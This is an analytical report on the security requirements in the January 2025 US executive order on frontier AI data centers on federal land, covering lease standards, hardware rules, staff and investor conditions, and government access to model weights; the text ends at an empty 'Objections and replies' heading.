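# Security requirements in the January 2025 US executive order on AI infrastructure on federal sites

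## The January 2025 order and what it set out to protect

Executive Order 14141 directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land for the largest class of AI data center and to write security duties into the leases. President Joe Biden signed it on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025. The full text, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), fills 21 pages of the Federal Register, most of which deal with electricity, permits and environmental review. The security provisions take up a few paragraphs of section 4, on leasing, and use terms defined in section 3.

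### Model weights and frontier data centers

The main asset at stake is a file containing an AI model's weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up a model of the kind behind modern chatbots. A developer produces the weights by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips and adjusting the numbers until the outputs are good. Section 3(t) of the January 2025 order defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that helps determine the model's output for a given input.

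According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the weights of a frontier model represent hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and labor, yet an adversary who steals them can easily use them. But according to the report, weights also run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, as a departing engineer can with an idea. A thief has to move a very large file out of a data center unnoticed, which gives defenders a point at which to stop the theft.

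Three months before the order, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would let an outsider recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities at much lower cost. It named weights as the chief example, along with training data and code in some cases. It judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain the results of American AI work and use them for their own security goals. The methods it listed from past cases were research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage, so physical barriers and network defenses would stop only some of them.

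Section 3(r) of Biden's order defines "lab-security measures" broadly, as steps to detect, prevent or mitigate physical, cyber or other threats to a data center's operation, threats to the integrity of what it stores, or threats of unauthorized access to what it stores. The definition covers defenses against unauthorized copying of files, tampering with a training run and attacks on the cooling system. Some people who followed the order were worried about sabotage. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, a newsletter interview with the official who led the drafting and two outside analysts, one of the analysts, Tim Fist of the think tank Institute for Progress, mentioned research on how exposed current AI data centers are to cheap drone strikes and to attacks on the networks and power supplies around them.

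The scheme covered only a "frontier AI data center", which section 3(m) defines as a data center that a developer could use, within a reasonable time, to make a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art in performance or in the computation used to make it. The definition sets no threshold for chips, megawatts or training operations. The standard changes as the field advances, because the comparison is with the state of the art at the time the developer makes the model. The definition also depends on what the data center can do, so one large enough to train a frontier model would qualify even if its tenant used it only to run finished models.

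The drafters had in mind sites that would use power on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Ben Della Rocca, who led the work as a director on the White House's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the computing power behind frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Even allowing for more efficient chips, he expected single training runs to need gigawatts of electricity within a few years.

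### The leasing scheme

Della Rocca called construction on federal land the centerpiece of the order. The appeal was speed, since a company building on a Defense or Energy Department site avoids many of the state and local land-use permits that delay data centers elsewhere. He acknowledged that federal land also brings extra federal permitting, chiefly review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. To limit the delay, Biden told the agencies to work quickly, with the goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025.

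Companies would build and pay for the data centers on federal land, and the government would speed up the paperwork. Under section 4(h), companies could own the facilities they built, and the owner, operator and builder could be different firms. They would pay fair market value for the land and cover the costs of the agencies' environmental reviews, any new transmission lines, the clean power plants the data center needed, and dismantling the data center at the end of its life.

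The calendar was short for projects of this size.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three suitable sites, "if possible" |
| 15 March 2025 | The Interior Department identifies land for clean power plants to serve them |
| 31 March 2025 | Defense and Energy open competitive solicitations, which close within 30 days |
| 30 June 2025 | The two departments announce winners and complete the framework for lease applications |
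| 1 January 2026 | Target date for starting construction |
| 31 December 2027 | Target date for operation at full capacity |

Between the first and third steps, each secretary had to decide whether the law allowed a lease on each site. The order calls sites that passed this check "cleared", and its instructions for the solicitations allow for there being none by referring to cleared sites "if any". Applicants then had at most a month to submit plans for financing, construction and labor standards, along with their planned AI training and proposed security measures.

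Section 4(g) allowed winners of the competition to apply for permits, and section 4(h) allowed them to apply for a lease under the new framework. The construction and operation dates were also targets, subject to other laws. A company could therefore win the competition in June 2025 and have no security obligations to the government until it signed a lease months later.

The order also set conditions beyond the security terms. Tenants had to match the data center's electricity use, hour by hour, with new clean generation. They had to buy an appropriate share of advanced chips made in the United States, or work on a plan to qualify such chips for use. They also had to plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms. Any of these conditions could deter a developer, who would then not be bound by the security terms.

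### Whom the order could bind

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can tell a secretary what to do with land that Congress has put in the secretary's charge, but it cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. The entry *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, accordingly classes the order as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

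The January 2025 order applied security requirements to companies through leases or contracts and through regulation. It placed most of its security duties on "non-Federal parties", which section 3(v) limited to private entities that enter into a contract with the Defense or Energy Department under the scheme. Section 4(i) also gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue rules, with penalties, to protect computing hardware, but only at frontier sites that his department managed. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same requirements on its own sites as far as the law allowed.

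Even on federal land, the secretaries had to require the listed lease terms only to the extent consistent with their legal authority and with national defense, national security or the public interest. This gave them discretion to drop or soften a term. Section 11 contains the usual clause that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a rival bidder or a citizen could not sue over a missing security term.

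The order's larger limit was that it covered only federal sites. A company that trained a frontier model on private land, whether owned or rented, took on no security duty under the order, however advanced the model. Much of the industry's building was already going ahead without a federal lease. Microsoft had said it would spend $80 billion on AI data centers in 2025, and a week after Biden signed the order, OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion over four years. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later asked the government to let companies build on federal lands "alongside private lands, when doing so aids permitting". A company that can build on either can turn down a federal site if the conditions are too burdensome.

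The lease terms did not cover AI data centers off federal land, and little else there served the same purpose. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a think-tank report written after the order was revoked, found that policymakers had mostly treated AI data centers as ordinary data centers or critical infrastructure, with no separate effort on cybersecurity requirements for them. Biden's order also offered some help that required neither a federal lease nor security commitments. Section 9 directed permitting agencies to assign dedicated staff to AI infrastructure across the country, and directed the Army Corps of Engineers to look for existing nationwide permits that could speed up data center construction.

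### Where the security conditions came from

The clearest precursor to the January 2025 order is NSM-25, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024. Section 3.1 directed the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits, approvals and incentives for AI infrastructure, but did not make this help conditional on security. Section 3.2 made it policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services, with government help for companies where necessary. The January 2025 order linked the two by putting security duties in the leases for federal sites. Its statement of principles cites NSM-25 and calls for safeguards to improve the "cyber, supply-chain, and physical security" of the laboratories where companies develop, store and use powerful AI.

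Think tanks were moving toward the same idea during 2024. In June, the Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024) opened a series of papers aimed at building AI computing infrastructure in the United States, speeding up new energy technologies to power it, and developing security technology to protect the resulting intellectual property. In October, the Institute for Progress argued that the main technological obstacle to 5-gigawatt clusters in the United States was new power capacity, which suggested that energy was what companies most needed from government. On 17 December, four weeks before the order, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) proposed leasing federal land for AI data centers through competitive bidding, with stricter security protocols than at conventional sites. The order's link to NSM-25 is explicit,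 but its link to the think tanks rests on timing and resemblance. Della Rocca talked about permits when explaining to ChinaTalk why the drafters chose federal land.

The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* gives the fullest argument for trading land and permits for security and best explains the reasoning, though it came out just after the signing and so cannot have been a source for the order. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, who wrote the series' policy papers, start from a market failure. AI companies are racing each other, and defending a data center against a state-backed hacking group is expensive, so a company that pays for the defense risks falling behind one that does not. A theft would also harm the public, which has no say in the company's budget. Fist and Datta cite a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, who concluded that protecting models from sophisticated attackers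 would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Companies also lack expertise that the intelligence agencies have.

They propose tying the security requirement to faster access to energy, which they believe every leading company wants. Fist told ChinaTalk that security spending, otherwise a competitive handicap, then becomes "a strong commercial decision". He expected developers to use their best models internally before releasing them, which leaves attackers fewer ways in, and he thought delaying a theft was worth the cost even if the models "will likely get stolen" in the end. He acknowledged "some hand-waving" in the theory.

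Fist and Datta cite the CHIPS and Science Act as a precedent for such conditions. Semiconductor companies that took federal money under the act had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China and Russia, and the government could take the money back if they broke the terms. Biden's order offered land at market rent, quicker permits and a study of whether existing loan programs might help, which is a weaker inducement than a subsidy. The argument also depends on the benefit being hard to get elsewhere. If a rival can find power and land in the private market, the tenant on the federal site pays security costs that the rival avoids, and only a real gain in speed would make up for them.

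Fist and Datta doubted that the order met that test. They objected that it had no comprehensive plan for the environmental reviews that building on federal land triggers, that it did nothing to relieve the shortage of gas turbines, and that its clean-power rule put companies building in the United States at a disadvantage. They also thought its security requirements were too weak to keep strategically important AI technology from adversaries. They urged the incoming Trump administration to issue a new order that would fix these problems, with stronger security duties for companies and more help from the intelligence agencies in meeting them.

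## Security conditions from application to lease

Fist and Datta thought the order's security requirements were weak, but whether they were right depends largely on the phrases qualifying those requirements. A developer would have faced the requirements in four stages: a security plan in its application, a comparison with rival bids, security standards in its lease, and later Defense Department rules on computing hardware. The secretaries of Defense and Energy could give security little weight in the first two stages but had less freedom over the lease. However, the lease terms relied on standards that nobody had yet chosen, and the order set no date for choosing them.

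### The qualifying phrases

*Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (Biden, 2025) describes the lease terms as "contractual obligations" that the two departments "will impose" on developers, "consistent with applicable law". The order also subjects each term to its test of national defense, national security or the public interest, which in practice the secretaries would have applied.

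The order's qualifier "consistent with applicable law" is routine in executive orders and left the departments little choice. The federal appeals court in Washington interpreted similar wording in 2002, in *Building and Construction Trades Department, AFL-CIO v. Allbaugh*. President George W. Bush had told agencies, "to the extent permitted by law", neither to require nor to forbid project labor agreements on government-funded construction. These agreements with unions set pay and conditions for a whole project before hiring begins. Construction unions sued and lost. The judges explained that an agency had to carry out the president's instruction unless a statute prevented it, in which case it had to follow the statute. By the same reasoning, a secretary with the power to put a security standard in a lease could not use the qualifier as a reason to leave it out.

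The leasing laws' references to national defense and the public interest gave the secretaries much more discretion over lease terms. *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service guide by Richards, explains that an executive order has legal force only if it rests on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Congress delegated the power to grant these leases. The military leasing law, section 2667 in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, allows leases of land that the armed forces do not currently need, on terms that the secretary "considers will promote the national defense or to be in the public interest". Section 7256 in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* gives the Energy Secretary a similar power over property at sites that the department is closing or reconfiguring, on terms that promote "national security or the public interest".

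Biden's order combines the tests in the two laws, so the drafters probably wrote its qualifiers to match them. Congress gave this judgment to the secretaries, so a president can direct how they use it but cannot remove the need for it.

The qualifiers also differ from one subsection to the next, as the Federal Register text shows.

| Subsection | What the secretaries had to do | Limit, apart from what the law allowed |
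|---|---|---|
| 4(e) | Require applicants to submit security and training plans | Only as far as the secretaries "agree that such requirements promote" national defense, national security or the public interest |
| 4(g) | Consider security and governance in choosing winners | Only as far as they "agree that the listed characteristics promote" the same aims |
| 4(h) | Require security standards in leases or contracts | Only as far as "consistent with" the same aims |
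| 4(i), Defense | Issue rules on computing hardware within a year | "As needed to implement or build upon" the security requirements |
| 4(i), Energy | Impose substantively the same requirements | None |

A requirement that must promote national security is easier to drop than one that need only be consistent with it. Under 4(e), the departments could leave out the security plan if the secretaries did not agree that it would help. Under 4(h), a secretary could not drop a security standard merely because its usefulness was in doubt. There had to be a conflict, for example if the standard would delay a data center the military urgently needed. Even so, "the public interest" is broad enough to include cost and speed, so a secretary who wanted a less demanding lease could probably have found a reason.

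Few people could have challenged a secretary's decision to drop a security term. The order could not be enforced through lawsuits, so White House supervision was the main check. A developer had a better chance of challenging a security demand it thought too heavy. In *Allbaugh*, the judges noted that someone harmed by an agency's unlawful decision could still file a bid protest or sue over that decision. A bidder could therefore have argued that a particular security condition exceeded the secretary's powers under the leasing law.

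### The application and the choice of winners

Under section 4(e), each applicant would submit a plan for the "frontier AI training" it proposed to do on the site and a plan for lab-security measures, "including personnel and material access requirements". Officials need both because they cannot judge whether defenses are adequate without knowing what a data center will hold. A site that trains new models, for example, holds unfinished weights and training code that a site running finished models may not need.

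Outside its definitions, the order uses the term "lab-security measures" only in its requirements for applicants' plans. The definition covers threats to a data center's operation as well as theft, so an applicant would have had to consider sabotage and physical attack. But the order set no minimum level of protection for the plan. It asked for measures that "could be associated with" running the site, and it said the plans were meant to collect information for choosing among applicants. The solicitation stayed open for 30 days, in which a company with an established security program could describe it, but a newer company would have had to design one on paper.

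The secretaries then had to compare the proposals on at least sixteen criteria. Criterion 4(g)(iv) covers an applicant's proposed "safety and security measures, including cybersecurity measures" and its "capabilities for such implementation". Capabilities mattered because an applicant could otherwise have copied an ambitious plan from published guidance without the staff to carry it out. The secretaries also had to consider partner organizations, so a property developer with no experience of protecting AI models could have relied on a cloud company or an AI laboratory in its bid.

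Criterion 4(g)(xiii) is the presence of management structures "to help ensure sound governance of work performed at the site". The order does not define sound governance, and the criterion does not mention security. It is still relevant to security because the order allowed different firms to own, build and operate a data center. If an intruder got in through a contractor's account, for instance, it would matter whether one firm was clearly responsible for that account and had the authority to close it.

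The secretaries had to consider these two criteria, subject to the qualifier, but the order gave no weights or passing scores. Most of the other fourteen covered matters such as finance, energy and water use, labor standards, electricity prices, and experience with construction and permits. A secretary could have rejected every bid with weak security or let a strong financing plan make up for the weakness. The last criterion allowed for "other considerations of national defense, national security, or the public interest", which would have let the secretaries give security more weight.

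Some of Biden's other aims could have conflicted with security. Criterion 4(g)(vi) favored plans to commercialize or otherwise use model weights and other intellectual property developed at the site. The secretaries also had to choose, subject to a caveat, at least one bid from a consortium of small or medium-sized organizations if they received one with "the appropriate qualifications". Such a consortium might have had less money and fewer specialists to defend against a foreign intelligence service. The secretaries could have addressed this by making adequate security one of the qualifications.

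The order also told the secretaries to consult the Attorney General about how their choices would affect competition in AI. It did not require them to consult the Director of National Intelligence about the bidders' security, although it gave the director a later role in choosing standards and writing rules.

Nothing in the order, including 4(g) and 4(h), required the departments to copy the winner's security plan into the lease, so winning did not make the proposed measures binding. A company could therefore have won partly on a strict plan and then signed a lease that held it only to the general standards. The leasing laws gave the secretaries enough freedom over terms to prevent this by making the plan part of the contract.

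### Security standards in the lease

*Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (Dockendorf, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's note to clients two days after the signing, traced the security mandates to subsection 4(h)(iv), which told the departments to "require adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security". Supply-chain security means checking that equipment and software from outside suppliers have not been tampered with. Government guidelines are often voluntary, but a lease term requiring adherence would have made them binding on the company that signed it.

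The terms were to protect facilities, equipment, devices, systems, data and other property, "including AI model weights". They covered anything that a company developed, acquired, modified, used or stored at the site or "in the course of work ...". Read literally, they would have covered the weights of a model that a company trained on a federal site and then copied to its own servers in another state, because the company had developed the weights at the site. If the terms had covered only the copy on federal land, a thief could have targeted the other one.

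A lessee would have had reason to resist the broad reading. In *Allbaugh*, the judges distinguished between conditions on work in which the government had a financial interest and attempts to control a contractor's unrelated business. The case concerned labor law and would not have settled a dispute over model weights, but a company could have made a similar argument about servers that were neither on federal land nor part of the leased project. The departments could have avoided the dispute by stating in each lease whether the standards still applied to weights moved off the site.

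The departments would also have had to decide who was bound. Subsection 4(h)(iv) requires adherence to the standards but does not specify which company must adhere. The next item, on cooperation with the AI Safety Institute, applies to parties "owning or operating frontier AI data centers". If a data center company held the lease and rented its computers to an AI developer, the developer might have had no contract with the government and so fallen outside the order's definition of non-Federal parties. But the developer would have controlled the weights, the training code and most of the staff with access to them. To make the standards effective, the lease would have had to require the data center company to impose them on its customers and subcontractors.

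The order required the Commerce Department, acting through the directors of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute (AISI), to choose the standards. After consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, the directors had to identify "available standards and guidelines to which adherence shall be required". The word "available" meant that they could use existing documents without waiting for new ones. The order did not specify how strict the standards had to be or which kind of attacker a data center had to withstand.

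Under the order, the standards "should" reflect guidance that NIST had developed under two earlier executive orders, one on cybersecurity from 2021 and one on AI from 2023. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, but left the January 2025 order in force. For the next six months, Commerce was therefore still instructed to use guidance from a program that no longer had a presidential order behind it. Commerce could still draw on the 2021 order and other existing guidance to write the lease standards, but it had lost some of the direction that the drafters had counted on.

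AISI also had to support the "ongoing improvement" of this part of the scheme by writing security guidelines for training and running frontier models. This instruction best matched the problem, because general cybersecurity standards do not specifically cover the theft of model weights. It had no deadline either, and the order did not specify whether companies that had already signed leases would have to follow guidelines AISI published later.

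If the lease terms were consistent with the qualifiers, the departments had to include some security standards. Subsection 4(h)(iv) left open how strict the standards would be, how far they would apply beyond the site and how compliance would be checked. It did not require inspections, independent audits or reports of break-ins. A department could have added these requirements under its leasing powers, and without them it would have had trouble finding out whether a lessee was following the standards.

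### Rules on computing hardware

In addition to the lease terms, subsection 4(i) gave the Secretary of Defense until 14 January 2026 to issue rules with "heightened safeguards to protect computing hardware" on sites that his department managed and that held frontier AI infrastructure. He first had to consult the Secretaries of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and the president's national security adviser. The rules had to cover hardware that a company acquired, developed, stored or used on the site.

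The rules had to require conformity with "appropriate high-impact level standards" from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets security controls for cloud services that federal agencies use. They also had to provide for "appropriate penalties consistent with applicable authorities". The word "appropriate" left the Secretary room to choose which FedRAMP High controls to apply to a private AI data center and what penalties to set. He also had to review the rules at least once a year and make any necessary changes, so a lessee could not have assumed that its duties would stay the same throughout a long lease.

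FedRAMP High appears only in this subsection. Until the rules took effect, the order did not require a lessee to meet the FedRAMP High controls unless Commerce included them in the lease standards or a department added them to the lease. The rules also had a narrower subject than the lease terms, which expressly covered weights and data. Safeguards on servers and storage devices help protect the files on them, but an employee with legitimate access could copy a model without touching the hardware.

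The subsection appears to contain a drafting error. The rules were to implement the objectives of "subsection 4(g)(iv)" or the requirements established under it, but 4(g)(iv) is a criterion for choosing winners. The requirements for leases are in 4(h)(iv). Other cross-references have the same fault. Subsection 4(h)(iii), on costs, cites "(g)(ii)" for the purchase of clean power, which is in 4(h)(ii), and the definition of non-Federal parties cites 4(g) for contracts that 4(h) describes. Most likely, the lease terms were once in subsection (g) and the drafters did not update every reference. The mistake would probably not have invalidated the rules, since the Secretary could also "build upon" the objectives of the cited item, but a company that opposed the rules could have used it to dispute their scope.

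The Energy Secretary had to impose "substantively the same requirements" on Energy Department sites, "to the extent authorized by law". This instruction has no national defense or public interest qualifier, so on paper it left the Energy Secretary less choice than the instructions on leases did. It also has no separate deadline, and the department could hardly match Defense's rules before Defense had written them, so a delay at Defense would probably have delayed Energy too.

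### No air gap or classified facilities

Section 4 did not require an air gap, the complete separation of a computer or network from outside networks. Several provisions imply that the data centers would have outside connections. Subsection 4(a)(viii) directed the departments to favor sites with "ready access to high-capacity telecommunications networks". The spare computing capacity that tenants had to plan to offer under 4(h)(viii) would normally go to customers working elsewhere. The selection criterion on commercializing model weights also suggests outside connections.

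A developer could still have isolated part of a site, for example by training its models on a separate network and serving customers from other machines in the same complex. Commerce could also have chosen standards that required such separation for the most sensitive systems. But a developer that proposed a fully isolated data center would have struggled to meet the duty to make spare capacity available.

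The order also did not require facilities built for classified information, which need government approval and limit access to people with security clearances. Throughout section 4, the word "cleared" refers to the legal check on a site, not to security clearance. The strictest standard that section 4 names, FedRAMP High, is for unclassified information. The military leasing law in the U.S. Code lets companies build on leased land to "commercial standards", with protection against attack appropriate to the location and the activities there. A secretary could have asked for more in a particular lease, but the developer would have had to agree and pay for it.

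### Penalties and late standards

Before signing a lease, a developer risked little more than losing the competition. A poor security plan could count against its bid, and a winner that disliked the terms could decline to sign.

After signing, a company that failed to follow the required standards would have broken its contract. The order lists no penalties for this, so the remedies would have come from the lease and general contract law. The military leasing law also requires that a lease let the secretary revoke it at any time, unless he determines that omitting this power would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Revocation would have been a severe threat to a company that had invested billions of dollars in a site, so its lenders would probably have pressed to omit the power or limit it to serious breaches. The Energy Department's leasing law does not require a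 similar clause, so that department would have had to negotiate one.

The president's instruction to provide for penalties did not by itself authorize the Secretary of Defense to impose fines. Under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may impose a sanction only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The Secretary therefore needed a statute, and the order did not name one.

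Two existing statutes might have been used to enforce the security conditions. Section 2672 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations to protect property under the department's jurisdiction, custody or control, including traffic rules on military bases. The Secretary must post the regulations conspicuously on the property, and anyone who breaks them faces a fine, up to 30 days in prison, or both. Section 797 of Title 50 raises the maximum prison term to a year, but it applies only to someone who "willfully" breaks a security regulation for Defense Department property. A company that had carelessly left a server exposed would probably not have been liable under it.

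Neither law fits a private data center well. The government would still have owned the land, but the order allowed the company to own the buildings and equipment, so a lessee could have argued that its servers were not Defense Department property. Section 797 also covers regulations such as those on guards, entry to a site, and protection against "destruction, loss, or injury" by accident, enemy action or sabotage. These would cover an intruder damaging the cooling system more clearly than a hacker copying weights, since copying leaves the original file in place. The Energy Secretary could not have used the Defense Secretary's powers under either statute, and would have needed another legal authority to impose fines on Energy Department sites.

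The timing weakened the position further, because a developer could easily have been ready to sign before the standards or the rules existed. The hardware rules were due two weeks after the target date for starting construction. After Trump took office, the law firm Alston & Bird warned that the new administration might see the order's deadlines as "not reasonably attainable".

If the standards were late, a department could delay the lease, which would defeat the order's aim of building quickly. It could choose existing standards itself under its leasing powers and write them into the contract. Or it could require the company to follow whatever standards Commerce identified later. That would have kept the project moving, but the company would have had no specific standards to follow in the meantime, and it might have refused to accept costs it could not estimate. If the department signed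 a lease without either provision, it would have needed the lessee's agreement to change the lease later.

A delay in the Defense Department's hardware rules would have mattered less during construction, before the first servers arrived and there were AI chips to protect. But the order encouraged companies to start operating at lower capacity before the target date for full operation. A company that did so before the department issued its rules could not have been fined for breaking them, and any duty to protect the hardware would have come from its lease.

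## Conditions on staff, investors and government access to models

Besides its lease standards and hardware rules, which dealt mainly with buildings, machines and files, the January 2025 order had provisions on site staff, investors and the government's own use of the models. The staff provision only called for proposals from applicants, but the investor term gave the secretaries broad power over particular people and companies.

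### Staff access and security clearances

The lab-security measures in the plans applicants submitted under section 4(e) had to include "personnel and material access requirements", a phrase the order does not define. Applicants would presumably have described who could enter the server halls, log in to systems holding model weights, or handle storage devices.

Applicants could also choose how strictly to vet staff, because Section 4 has no rule on background checks, citizenship or security clearances. One selection criterion was the "capabilities and acumen" of the applicant's scientists, engineers and other essential workers, but this is a test of skill and does not cover security risk.

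A binding rule on staff would have had to come from the lease standards that the Commerce Department was to choose, or from a term that the Defense or Energy Department added. The lease standards covered "cyber, supply-chain, and physical security", a list that leaves out personnel security. Commerce could still have restricted staff indirectly, because physical and cyber standards usually limit who can enter a room or hold an account. These limits are less effective against an employee who misuses legitimate access.

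The government's rules for classified work are far more demanding. A company that needs classified information must first get a facility clearance, which covers the company, not a building, according to a briefing by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2023). *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists the conditions. The company must be organized under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business conduct. Its senior manager and the officials in charge of security and insider threats must be eligible for classified access, and the security and insider threat officials must also be US citizens. The company must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that clearing it would be against the national interest.

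An employee then needs a personnel clearance. The government investigates the employee and decides whether they are eligible. The employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. According to the eCFR, the employer must continue to report adverse information about cleared staff and suspicious attempts to get information from them, and government reviewers can inspect the company without notice.

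A developer on a federal site could not have adopted the security clearance system on its own. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for a facility clearance, and the company must need classified information for government work. A private company's model weights are not classified just because they are valuable. The departments could have copied parts of the system into a lease, such as background checks and a duty to report suspicious approaches, but they would have had to decide who would run the checks and pay for them. If they had also applied the citizenship rule to everyone with access to weights, they would have shut out any foreign researchers on the developer's staff.

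### Reporting and limiting investors

Subsection 4(h)(vi) required the departments to include two duties concerning investors in each lease. The company had to report information about capital from "any person" involved in building, owning or operating the site's AI infrastructure, or in developing, operating or using the models that ran there. It also had to limit the involvement of anyone whom the Secretary of Defense or Energy identified "on national security grounds". NSM-25, the October 2024 memorandum, had listed investment schemes among the ways foreign states had obtained American technology. An investor may be able to request technical briefings or a board seat without any breach of security.

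The term applied to American as well as foreign investors and set no minimum stake. The order defines AI infrastructure to include power plants and transmission lines as well as data centers, so companies could have had to report a lender to a power plant on the site. The main limit was that companies had to report only "as appropriate to evaluate risks to national security", so a department could have exempted small or passive investments.

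The order's text in the Federal Register covers the involvement of people the secretaries designate, as well as their money. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes the power more narrowly, as a limit on investments or capital from those people. Read literally, the text would have let a secretary keep a particular contractor, or even a particular engineer, away from a site. This was the closest that section 4 came to vetting staff, although it would have worked case by case and only after a secretary had noticed someone.

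Suppose an AI developer won a site, and a foreign government's investment fund owned 8 percent of the developer's shares but had no board seat. Officials told reporters that a company would own what it created on the leased land (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*). The fund would therefore have had a stake in the business that owned the model weights, but no automatic right to see them.

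The developer would first have had to report the fund's investment, unless the department had exempted holdings of that kind. The department would probably have wanted a report even if the developer had argued that the fund's money paid for something else, such as an overseas office, because money in a company's general account is hard to trace to one project.

Officials would then have had to judge the risk. Besides the size of the holding, they would have needed to know whether the fund received technical reports, could send staff to work at the developer, or had a right to buy more shares.

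If the secretary was worried, the mildest step would have been to keep the fund's representatives away from the site and from technical information. A stricter step would have been to bar the developer from spending the fund's money on the site. The secretary might also have wanted the fund to sell its shares, but "limit" is a weak word for requiring a sale, and a company usually cannot force a shareholder out unless the shareholder agreed to this in advance. Settling the question before signing the lease would have been safer for both sides, because otherwise the developer might have invested billions of dollars in the site and then received a demand it could not meet.

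If the developer in the example had only rented computers from the company that held the lease, that company would have owed the report but might not have known who the developer's investors were. It would have needed a rental contract that required the developer to disclose them. The same problem would have come up with any startup that rented the site's spare computing capacity to run its models.

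The rules for cleared companies are narrower but clearer. They focus on foreign ownership, control or influence, and a cleared company must report material changes on a standard government form. According to eCFR, it must also report talks that may reasonably lead to a foreign investor gaining effective ownership or control. Subsection 4(h)(vi) set no form, timetable or criteria for the secretaries' decisions and gave companies and investors no way to contest them.

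### Evaluations and government use

Subsections 4(h)(v) and 4(h)(vii) together called for AISI evaluations, recurring assessments, and government access to the models.

| | AISI agreement, 4(h)(v) | Recurring assessments, 4(h)(vii) | Government access, 4(h)(vii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was bound | Owners and operators of frontier AI data centers | Owners and operators of AI data centers on federal sites | Owners and operators of AI data centers on federal sites |
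| Which models | Those developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site or in the course of work there | Those developed on federal sites | Those developed on federal sites, and "critical resources derivative of such models" |
| Purpose | To assess national-security or other significant risks | To assess national-security implications | To use the models for national security |

The lease would have required the company to sign a memorandum of understanding with AISI. Such a memorandum is a written statement of how two parties intend to work together, and it often has no legal force. The order left its contents open apart from the general aim of joint research and evaluations. The order did not require a company to have a model tested before releasing it, set a standard the model had to pass, or let AISI block a release. A reluctant company could have signed and then cooperated little.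 A data center company that rented its computers to developers would also have needed their consent before AISI could test their models.

The term on government use required companies to take "appropriate steps" to help the government use AI for national security, military preparedness and intelligence, including the recurring assessments. As appropriate, and consistent with procurement law, companies also had to commit to give the government access to models for national-security work. A developer with a policy against military uses would have had to reconsider it, or negotiate an exception, before signing a lease. It could have cited the order's requirement that access be consistent with NSM-25. The memorandum's stated aim, in the copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, is to use AI "while protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety".

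The price was to be "at terms at least no less favorable than current market rates", without specifying to whom the terms had to be favorable. The phrase most naturally means that the government would pay the market price or less, since the company was making the commitment, but a company could have argued that it was entitled to at least the market price.

The order also left "access" undefined. It could have meant an account for officials to query a model on the company's computers, or a copy of the weights on a government network. A senior official told reporters that the required share of American-made chips could be worked out in the leases, according to Axios' *White House unveils AI data center executive order* (2025). The departments would probably have had to define access in the leases too.

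### Effects on the risk of theft

Evaluations and government use would have done little to prevent model theft. An evaluator might find that a model can help an amateur break into computer networks, but the test would not make the model's file harder to copy. Biden said the evaluations were meant to find safety and security risks in the models and to judge how far they could serve national security. The order also told AISI to evaluate the security implications of publicly available models that Commerce considered globally significant, including ones with no connection to a federal site.

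Evaluations could still have helped indirectly by showing which models would do the most harm if malicious actors obtained them, and officials could then have asked for stronger defenses around those models. But section 4 did not link evaluation results to security requirements, so a worrying result would not have automatically raised the security standards in the lease.

Whether the terms would have made theft easier depends on the kind of access. If evaluators and officials used a model through accounts on the company's computers, the weights would have stayed there. The company would have had more accounts to protect, and a stolen account would have let an intruder use the model but not normally copy the weights. The test results would also have needed protection, because a report on how to get around a model's safeguards would help an attacker.

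A second copy of the weights, held by a government agency, would have added much more risk. A classified government network may be better defended than a commercial data center, but a thief could steal whichever copy was easier to reach. The lease would have bound the company but not the agency, so the agency's own rules would have had to protect its copy. Modified versions made for government use would have needed the same protection. The order's preference for avoiding "vendor lock-in", or dependence on one supplier, could have led to more copies by encouraging agencies to seek versions they could move between systems.

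Government use could also have made a developer subject to clearance rules. An agency that wanted the developer's staff to work with classified information could have sponsored the company for a facility clearance. The government contract would then have required checks on staff doing classified work, but not necessarily on everyone who could access the model weights.

### Objections and replies

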